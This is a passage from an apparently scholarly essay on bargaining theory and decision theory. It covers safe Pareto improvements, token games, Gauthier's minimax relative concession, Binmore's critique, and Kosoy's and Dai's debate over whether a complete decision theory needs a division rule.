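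The guarantee does little for A and B. Their efficient outcomes run from (0, 6) to (12, 0), so the lowest efficient payoff for each is 0, and the guarantee gives them (0, 0), which they already get by walking away. It helps only if failure would otherwise leave them worse off than walking away. If their incompatible demands would lead to a fight with payoffs (−5, −5), the guarantee makes each of them better off by 5.

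DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that repeated renegotiation can fail to move A and B much above (0, 0), even if every round has to make both players better off. Suppose A believes that B will concede nearly everything in the last round as long as A keeps making small offers. A then makes the smallest offers it can. If B believes the same about A, both may gain very little, however many rounds there are.

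### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Changing a representative's goals works only if the other side can verify the change. That may be possible for a program, but it is much harder when the people with something at stake make the decision themselves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments that anyone can check by watching what happens.

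In one example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, each claims the disputed part, either with its navy or by announcement. Suppose each expects a payoff of nearly 5 from sending its navy while the other only makes an announcement. No agreement can give both what they expect, because their payoffs can total at most 7.

The countries can instead play a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect of their own, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each combination:

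| What they choose | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but this formula gives −4.) The token game therefore has the same strategic structure as the default game, so the countries should choose the words that correspond to the actions they would have chosen. Whatever they choose, neither does worse than it would have with the corresponding actions in the default game.

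The extra gains come from actions that neither country would otherwise take. If both claim the entire seaway, one with its navy and the other only by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. A lottery with two-to-one odds can decide which country sends its navy, giving average payoffs of (5, 2). Any trusted public lottery with those odds would work, and everyone can see whether the ships then go where they should.

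The requirement to keep the same structure severely limits this method. Each player's payoffs must all change by a single formula that multiplies by one number and adds another. An efficient outcome can't improve for both players, so its payoffs must stay the same. If the default game has two efficient outcomes with different payoffs for each player, each player's formula must leave two different payoffs unchanged, which is possible only if it changes none of them. A and B have this problem if (9, 2) and (3, 5) are both possible results of their bargaining. A token game then can't make their fight any less harmful. It can't help in the Demand Game either.

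Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this by having the players make payments to an outsider. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken get −9 each if both drive straight on, and a combined 6 otherwise. They first play the game with tokens that stand for their moves, then carry out one of the safe outcomes whatever the tokens were. If both tokens were "straight on", they pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security. This lowers their total from 6 to −18, which leaves each of them with −9 as before.

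The drivers sell this security before they play. If an investor expects each driver to choose "straight on" one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the drivers share the price. Driving straight on is as dangerous for them as before, so they have no reason to become more reckless. They must not learn the price until after they play, because they could infer from it what the investor expects them to do. The scheme also assumes that everyone can transfer utility without loss, which is a strong assumption when the two drivers may owe an investor 24.

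### Questions about adopting improvements

The 2024 guarantee assumes that the players choose their programs independently. In practice, an agent might announce its commitment first to influence the others. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the main argument still seems to hold in this case but needs more careful checking. If improvements are harder to arrange once one side has moved, agents who wait too long may lose the chance to make them.

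It is also unclear how much the parties must be able to verify. In the 2024 model, each program can check what another would have done in circumstances that never arose, so it can tell whether the other raised its demands because it expected failure to do less harm. A surrogate goal might require less verification, since the other side may only need to confirm that the successor has the new goal.

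The original strategies may also be the wrong point of comparison. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the parliaments do better with the new instructions than by telling their representatives to play the original game. But a parliament might still prefer a different instruction, such as an order to demand the desert in all circumstances.

Early decisions could accidentally rule out improvements. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This sensible rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to approve the change. The agenda proposes tests for whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such options, and reports that models have mostly reasoned poorly about the subject.

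### Which improvement to choose

Parties can adopt a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on how their original dispute would have ended, but they still have to agree on which improvement to adopt. Suppose fighting would give A and B payoffs of (−5, −5). A proposes replacing the fight with (9, 2), and B proposes (3, 5). Each agent would do far better under either proposal than by fighting, but if each insists on its own, they still fight.

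They could use a division rule, with the fight as the disagreement point. Nash's rule would give (7.25, 3.17), and the egalitarian rule would give (4.5, 4.5). A prefers Nash's rule and B prefers the egalitarian one, so they have the same disagreement as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

One player can solve this problem by accepting whichever improvement the other wants. DiGiovanni and colleagues attribute a version of this idea to Oesterheld and Conitzer. It works if exactly one player does this, but that player lets the other choose the shares, and each would rather be the one who chooses.

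The 2024 guarantee is a partial solution, because the players don't have to agree on anything above their lowest efficient payoffs. More generous replacements are harder to agree on, and they also affect the original bargaining. If A demands (9, 2) and B knows that a failed negotiation will lead to (7.25, 3.17), B has no reason to accept 2. With the fallback of (0, 0), B does better by accepting any positive offer.

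Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured the selection problem in 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. They treated the choice among improvements as a bargaining problem in which disagreement meant playing the original game. Allowing the players to pay each other made token-game improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make the choice among them harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

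## Is a decision theory incomplete without a division rule?

A and B must agree on shares before they can agree on a safe Pareto improvement, just as they had to when they reasoned alike and when they could enforce a deal. Perhaps the problem is the theory of rational choice they follow. A theory that requires A to maximise its utility but doesn't determine whether A should hold out for 9 or settle for 6 seems incomplete.

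### An argument in four premises

We can state this suspicion as an argument.

1. A complete decision theory recommends something in every decision problem, including problems that involve other reasoners.
2. Many of these problems have several efficient outcomes, which the parties rank in opposite orders.
3. Maximising utility doesn't select one of these outcomes, even when the agents' choices are correlated or they can enforce an agreement.
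4. Leaving the selection open costs everyone.

If all of this is true, a complete decision theory has to include a division rule.

The frontier for A and B shows that parties can rank efficient outcomes in opposite orders. Enforcement doesn't help them choose, because the folk theorem for program games shows that it makes every point on that frontier an equilibrium. Whether both parties would gain from adopting a division rule depends on the rule. Suppose they have none, A demands 9, and there is an 80% chance that B accepts and a 20% chance that the talks collapse. A then expects 7.2 and B expects 1.6. A would lose by switching to Nash's rule, which gives it 6, but both would do better at the frontier point (8, 2.67). If talks sometimes collapse, there is always some division that both would prefer to taking their chances, though they may disagree about which one to adopt.

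Slepnev suggested a shorter argument for the same conclusion in 2010. Suppose a program plays every game well. We could make it play each game against itself and record the results. The list would assign an outcome to every game, so it would amount to a division rule, although the outcomes might depend on more than the feasible set and the disagreement point. Slepnev thought such a canonical list of fair outcomes was very unlikely to exist, and concluded that a program that plays every game well is very unlikely too.

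He seems right that a theory with an answer for every game contains a division rule, even if no one has written it down. But the rule may be bad. A theory whose followers always held out for their favourite outcome would also have an answer for every game, and the listed outcome for A and B would be (0, 0).

A rule can also prevent breakdowns without being fair. Suppose A and B both accept that the agent whose name comes first alphabetically chooses the outcome, as long as the other gets at least 1. A then chooses (10.5, 1), and they waste nothing. But if A follows a perfectly fair rule and B follows a different one, both may get nothing. So the argument shows that the parties need a rule they both accept, and fairness matters mainly because it makes acceptance more likely. Strangers who look for a rule that treats them alike are more likely to find the same one than strangers who each look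 for an advantage.

Adding a division rule to a decision theory is hard because one agent can adopt a fair rule by itself but can't make other agents adopt the same one. If two complete theories contain different division rules, the followers of each will cooperate among themselves but may clash with followers of the other, as Stastny and colleagues' learning agents did.

### Gauthier's theory of rational cooperation

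The philosopher David Gauthier tried to provide both a reason to cooperate and a rule for setting the terms. According to the introduction to his Stanford lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he had by then spent almost twenty years on a contractarian theory of morality, which bases moral rules on what people would agree to. He published the finished theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which presents cooperation as the remedy for market failure. Gauthier thought that people don't need morality in a perfectly competitive market, because they reach an efficient outcome by each pursuing their own interests. Elsewhere they can do better by agreeing on a joint strategy, which gives each person a part to play.

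Gauthier's constrained maximisers do their part in the joint strategy that rational bargainers would have agreed on, provided they are confident enough that the others will do theirs. Straightforward maximisers always take the action that is individually best for them, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gauthier did not claim that cooperating pays better than defecting once the other player has cooperated. He argued that it pays to have the disposition, because other people can partly see it and will cooperate only with those who have it. Baumann's payoffs show how much people need to see. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let *q* be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind. If a fraction *r* of the population is constrained, the expected payoffs are

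1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* for a constrained maximiser and 1 + 3*rq* for a straightforward one.

The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/(2*r*), where *p* is the chance that constrained maximisers recognise one another, *q* is the chance that they fall for an impostor, and *r* is their share of the population. So *p* must be more than twice *q* if half the population is constrained, and more than six times *q* if only a tenth is.

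The account so far explains why agents might keep to a joint strategy, but not which one they should keep to. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Robert Sugden has to assume that some satisfactory theory of bargaining picks out a single joint strategy before he can explain what a constrained maximiser does.

Gauthier's own theory of bargaining has two stages. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than in the initial position. The parties then make concessions until their demands are compatible. A party's relative concession is

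(claim − final payoff) / (claim − initial payoff).

According to Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession, rational bargainers choose the outcome at which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. A claims 12 and B claims 6, so their concessions at various points on the frontier are as follows:

| Outcome | A's concession | B's concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
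| (9, 2) | 25% | 67% | 67% |
| (6.86, 3.43) | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| (6, 4) | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| (4.5, 4.5) | 63% | 25% | 63% |
| (3, 5) | 75% | 17% | 75% |

The principle selects (6.86, 3.43), the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome. Each agent concedes 43% of its maximum and keeps 57%, which is why Braybrooke (2010), in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, calls the principles of equal relative concession and equal relative advantage twins.

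Gauthier defended the principle by appealing to equal rationality. He argued that everyone wants to concede as little as possible, so nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession that they wouldn't make themselves.

He also excluded from the starting point of the bargaining anything a party could gain by threatening or coercing the other. In the earlier case where A has a device that can disable B's resource, the principle gives (7.5, 3) if the threat doesn't count and (9, 2) if it does, the same outcomes as Nash's rule.

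### Objections to Gauthier's bargain

In *Social Contract II*, Binmore (1988) shared Gauthier's aim of basing morality on an agreement between self-interested people, but rejected most of Gauthier's theory. Gauthier had asked whether there are principles of rational bargaining that apply as universally as expected utility maximisation does. Binmore answered that there aren't. He argued that the bargaining problem has no determinate solution until we know what moves the negotiators can make, and that the solution should then follow from each negotiator maximising expected utility, with no further principle.

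Some procedures do lead to Gauthier's outcome. In one that the economist Hervé Moulin constructed in 1984, the players name probabilities to compete for the right to propose a deal. If the other player accepts the winner's proposal, a referee holds a lottery between the proposed deal and no deal. Binmore objected that this game is unnatural. It isn't clear who would organise it, where the referee comes from, or why the players would obey the rules. He preferred procedures that assume as few unexplained constraints as possible, and these tend to lead to Nash's rule. His preference makes sense for predicting what people will do when nobody is in charge, but it is a further principle that doesn't follow from expected utility maximisation.

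Binmore also found an ambiguity in the appeal to equal rationality. When Gauthier wrote that everyone minimises their concession, "concession" was only a name for his formula, and anyone who maximises their payoff makes that number small by definition. When he wrote that nobody expects others to make a concession they wouldn't make themselves, the word meant an action that two people might both be in a position to take. Rational people may well act alike in identical circumstances, but the formula alone doesn't make A giving up 5.14 out of 12 the same action as B giving up 2.57 out of 6. Sloev and Lianos's rich and poor agents faced a similar problem in deciding whether acting alike meant scaling their contributions or their consumption.

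The stage where the parties make their claims also seems unnecessary. Both already know the feasible set, so neither learns anything from the other's claim. If they then name their concessions at the same time, they are in effect playing Nash's demand game, and the earlier claims shouldn't affect how they play it.

Gauthier and Binmore also disagreed about threats. Gauthier dismissed the strongest threats as idle, because rational bargainers reach agreement and never carry them out. Binmore replied that what people agree on depends on what would happen if they didn't agree, so a threat can affect the agreement without being carried out. This answers Gauthier's argument, but his conclusion might still be defensible, since a threat that nobody would want to carry out may not be credible.

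Binmore's most basic objection is to the disposition to cooperate. He granted that people would often gain by binding themselves, but called it indefensible to assume that they can do so without an enforcement mechanism. If they can't, the only agreements open to them are ones that nobody gains by breaking. This is a serious problem for a theory about human beings, who can change their minds, but less serious for agents that can submit programs and read each other's code. For those agents, the more important question is which joint strategy to write into the programs.

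Other critics doubt that rationality determines a unique division. Sugden argued in 1990 that some games have no single outcome that rational players must reach, and that Gauthier wasn't entitled to assume that bargaining has one. Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, makes a similar argument against both Gauthier's rule and Nash's. Both rules need symmetry to give a single answer, and Thrasher argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint that doesn't follow from rationality. Without it, an agent with more bargaining power could demand a larger share and still be fully rational. This seems to undermine Gauthier's attempt to derive justice from rational choice. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants a rule that many agents would accept, because people can accept symmetry without thinking that rationality requires it.

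Even when a rule picks a unique division, the agents may still have to choose how to reach it. Sugden points out that Gauthier's principle determines the parties' utilities, but that several joint strategies may produce the same utilities. People who can talk will pick one, but people who are each imagining what they would have agreed on can't. Gauthier had described a problem of this kind in 1975, using an example set in 1910. A traveller from Leicester has told a friend to meet her train in London at five past twelve. When it is too late to communicate, they both realise that two trains arrive at that time, at different stations. Gauthier suggested that they would both choose the Midland Railway's train because more people used that line. Neither of them cares which line is busier, so the difference helps them only as a focal point.

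### Gauthier changes his mind

In 1993 Gauthier gave up minimax relative concession and endorsed Nash's rule. For A and B, this changes the recommendation from (6.86, 3.43) to (6, 4). In 2013, in an article marking twenty-five years of *Morals by Agreement*, he proposed looking at the proportion of their potential gains that people receive in each outcome, and choosing the outcome in which the smallest proportion is as large as possible. For A and B, this gives (6.86, 3.43) again.

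He also changed his account of why people should cooperate. In 1986 he accepted the orthodox theory of rational choice and argued that a maximiser would choose to become constrained. In the later essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he calls that theory "mistaken" and proposes replacing it with one based on "Pareto-optimality and cooperation". Under the new theory, it can't be rational for each member of a group to take less than they could each get by acting together. People should therefore follow shared directives that lead to a fair and efficient outcome, provided others do too.

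This removes the awkward step from choosing a disposition to acting on it, but makes the need for a division rule more obvious. Every point on A and B's frontier is efficient, so telling them to reach an efficient outcome doesn't settle how they should divide the gains. Gauthier knew the arguments for each rule as well as anyone, and he still changed his mind twice about which one rational people would use. His changes of mind suggest that if rationality requires a particular rule, that rule is hard to identify.

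*The Gauthier Contract* objects that the revised theory also gives less practical guidance than Gauthier supposed. Its example is Americans who have stopped taking part in civic life. Everyone might be better off if they all took part, but the city repairs the roads whether or not a particular citizen attends a town meeting, so the citizen can't tell what taking part would achieve. Gauthier could answer that he asked people to do their part in a joint strategy, not to calculate the effect of each act. But he asked this only of people who expect others to cooperate, and someone who sees that most of their neighbours have stopped has little reason to expect it.

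### Are beliefs about the other agent enough?

A Bayesian can reject the incompleteness argument without proposing a division rule. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that a player only needs to assign probabilities to what the other players will do and then choose the action with the highest expected utility, as it would in a bet on the weather. On this view, the search for a special theory of games is a mistake.

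The approach gives A an answer. Suppose A and B again choose between programs for (9, 2) and (3, 5), and neither gains anything unless their choices match. If A thinks B will insist on (3, 5) with probability *q*, A expects 9(1 − *q*) from insisting on (9, 2) and 3*q* from giving way. A should therefore insist if *q* is below 75%. By the same reasoning, B should insist if it thinks the probability that A will insist is below 5/7, or about 71%.

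Suppose each agent considers the other equally likely to insist or to give way. A expects 4.5 from insisting and B expects 2.5, so both insist and get nothing. Neither has made a mistake by Kadane and Larkey's standard. If A had been nearly certain that B would insist, and B nearly certain that A would give way, the same theory would have led them to (3, 5). With the opposite beliefs, they would have reached (9, 2). The agents' prior probabilities determine their shares, and the theory doesn't specify where those probabilities should come from.

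This problem can also arise when interests don't conflict. Sugden describes two footballers on the same team. One has the ball and must pass it left or right, and the other must decide at the same moment which way to run. If both choose left, they have a 10% chance of scoring. If both choose right, the chance is 11%, and if their choices don't match, it is zero. Almost everyone can see that they should both choose right. But a player does better by choosing left if they think the other is more than about 52% likely to choose left.

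Sugden imagines a coach telling two players the day before a match to go right. One player asks why. Going right makes sense only if the other player does too, and the coach hasn't given the other player a reason either. The player is asking what to do given what the other will do, while the coach is telling them what to do together. The philosopher David Hodgson, who first described this kind of game in 1967, concluded that ordinary individual reasoning can't justify the obvious answer.

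Gauthier disagreed, and in 1975 he proposed a principle for such games that requires each player to choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. If both players follow it, they both go right. Sugden replies that a player still needs some reason to expect the other to follow the principle. Individual rationality doesn't provide one, even when everyone knows that everyone is rational.

In what Sugden and others call team reasoning, the players treat themselves as a team with a shared objective, find the plan that serves it best, and each carry out their part. This works for the footballers, since both want to score. For A and B, a shared objective would have to give weight to both their utilities, and the weights would determine their shares. Sugden suggests understanding constrained maximisation as a form of team reasoning in which an imagined bargain replaces the shared objective. That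 seems the right way to see its appeal, but it also means that the division of the gains depends entirely on the bargain.

The Bayesian can also reply that no decision theory supplies its own inputs, and that beliefs about other agents could be an input, just as preferences are. Nobody calls expected utility theory incomplete for not specifying whether people should prefer tea or coffee. This is a fair defence of the theory as advice to a single agent, since A can use it to choose an action given its beliefs. But people with different tastes in drinks can both do well, whereas A and B do badly if each expects the other to give way. They need compatible beliefs, and a theory that specified which beliefs both should have would also specify how to divide the gains.

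### Missing facts and outside standpoints

Slepnev raised a different doubt in 2010, that some games may look indeterminate only because their descriptions omit the information that determines the outcome in practice. His example was Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, where the division depends on how patient the players are. If we ignore their patience, an immediate division of the pie looks arbitrary.

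If this is right, A and B may not need a rule. If B loses from delay at three times the rate that A does, and they haggle in short rounds, we can expect them to end up near (9, 2). Slepnev's point probably covers many human negotiations, in which one side has a deadline or needs money soon. But it doesn't cover two programs that each name a target once, because there is no delay and so patience can't affect the split.

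If we kept adding facts until the description included the full text of both programs, it would determine the outcome, but only because the programmers had already made their choices. A programmer deciding what to write needs advice that doesn't take the finished program as given.

Yudkowsky objected to the demand for fairness itself when he responded to Slepnev's first proposal in 2009. He wrote that there is no "pure external Archimedean viewpoint" from which an outcome is good and fair, only agents who each maximise their own utility, use the same basic decision algorithm, know that they do, and understand the resulting correlation. One of the basic ideas of Gauthier's theory, by contrast, is an "Archimedean point", a position from which people can judge moral questions impartially.

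Wei Dai replied that Slepnev's proposal could itself be the common algorithm. Each agent would work out an outcome that is good and fair for everyone who uses the algorithm, and then do its part. The calculation would leave out agents that didn't use the algorithm, and they would presumably do worse. Dai soon noticed that Slepnev's formula didn't guarantee this, but the reply still seems correct in general. Agents can share a standard that has no authority beyond their sharing it, just as drivers can all keep to the left.

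Yudkowsky's objection therefore counts against the idea that a complete decision theory would reveal what is truly fair, but not against the need for a common rule. His account depends on the agents using the same algorithm. If that algorithm only has A and B maximise their own utilities and take account of their correlation, it doesn't determine whether they choose (9, 2) or (3, 5).

Binmore arrived at a similar view from economics. He described morality as a system of rules for selecting and sustaining equilibria in the game that a society plays. Once everyone expects such a rule to be followed, nobody gains by departing from it, so people can follow it without acting against their interests. This suggests leaving the theory of individual choice as it is and looking for the division rule in a society's shared expectations. The solution suits people who already live together, but A and B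 may not belong to the same society.

### Playing Chicken against a rock

Even if agents could share a complete theory, some of them might do better by not following it. Kosoy argued for this conclusion in 2023 with an example based on Chicken, the game between two drivers. We can use these payoffs:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 5 |
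| **Player 1 goes straight** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose an ideal theory, X, gives a unique outcome in every game.

1. A rock with "straight" written on it never swerves. Any sane theory swerves when it plays against the rock, so X gets 1 and the rock gets 5.
2. When X plays against X, the two players are in identical positions, so the unique outcome must treat them alike.
3. The best they can do is to let a shared coin decide who swerves. Each then expects 3.
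4. Against X, the rock therefore does better than X does.

Kosoy added that the players don't need an actual coin. If they play repeatedly, for example, they can take turns going straight.

The argument shows that no determinate theory can be the best one to have against every opponent. Determinate theories are still possible, since X is one. Kosoy used the argument to defend a theory of haggling agents whose results depend on their priors. That theory gives no unique answer, which critics might see as a defect, but Kosoy argued that no theory can avoid this because different priors do better in different situations.

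The claim that any sane theory always swerves against the rock seems the most doubtful step. X could instead refuse to swerve just often enough to remove the rock's advantage, as Yudkowsky proposed for unfair offers. If X swerves with a probability of 13/15, the rock's expected payoff is exactly 3, the same as X gets against itself. X's own expected payoff then falls to about −0.47, from the 1 it would get by always swerving. As with the program that returns 9, accepting this loss makes sense only if people put rocks on the road because they expect X to swerve. X must therefore either let some opponents outdo it or sometimes accept a loss for the sake of its policy.

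X also needs a number to aim for. In Chicken, it can work out from the game's symmetry that each player should get 3. To use the same method against an opponent that insists on (3, 5), A would first need a division rule to decide how much B should get.

Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory. In the same discussion, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai had raised a problem with a real decision theory in place of the rock. Most members of a population follow timeless or updateless decision theory, and a few follow causal decision theory. They meet in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody can tell which theory anyone else follows. The majority cooperate because their choices are correlated with those of most people they might meet. With Baumann's payoffs and a minority of 1%, the expected payoff is 2.97 for members of the majority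 and 3.97 for members of the minority.

A causal decision theorist in this population has no reason to adopt the majority's theory. This is arguably a more serious problem for the newer theory than the rock's success, since nobody proposes being a rock as a theory of rationality. Dai asked on what basis we can call the newer theory an advance if followers of an older one do better and can see that they do. One commenter answered that it is always an advantage to be someone whom others wrongly believe to be like them, just as it is to be the only person who knows how to cheat without being caught. This explains where the advantage comes from, but it doesn't give the minority a reason to join the majority, and a common rule is most useful when everyone has a reason to accept it.

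Kosoy answered that a causal decision theorist could switch to haggling and choose a prior that makes it slow to concede. In a three-player version of Dai's problem, it might then keep defecting while the other two cooperated, so it would lose nothing by switching. But if the three conceded at very different speeds, all of them might end up defecting.

Dai and Kosoy then discussed where a haggling agent's prior should come from. Dai said it would be "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice were subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy thought it clearly was subjective, and saw nothing wrong with that. Any agent that learns does best in the environments it considers likely from the start, so no prior is best in every possible world.

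This seems a good reply for an agent learning about nature, because the world doesn't adjust to the agent's prior and evidence will usually correct a poor one. The reply is less satisfying when two agents bargain, because each agent's prior is part of the other's environment. If A's prior leads it to concede slowly and B's leads it to concede quickly, A gets the larger share, and nothing B learns will show that A's prior was mistaken.

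Dai's list of unsolved problems also included the race to make commitments, and how people who can't inspect their own source code should reason about correlations with others. Updateless decision theory had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several old problems at once. By 2023 Dai was no longer sure it was even on the right track, and wrote that game theory for agents that use it is "generally more confusing" than anything causal decision theorists have to deal with. Kosoy thought later work had confirmed the theory's basic intuition, though not any of the early attempts to formalise it. Dai was not persuaded, and still considered most of the problems wide open.
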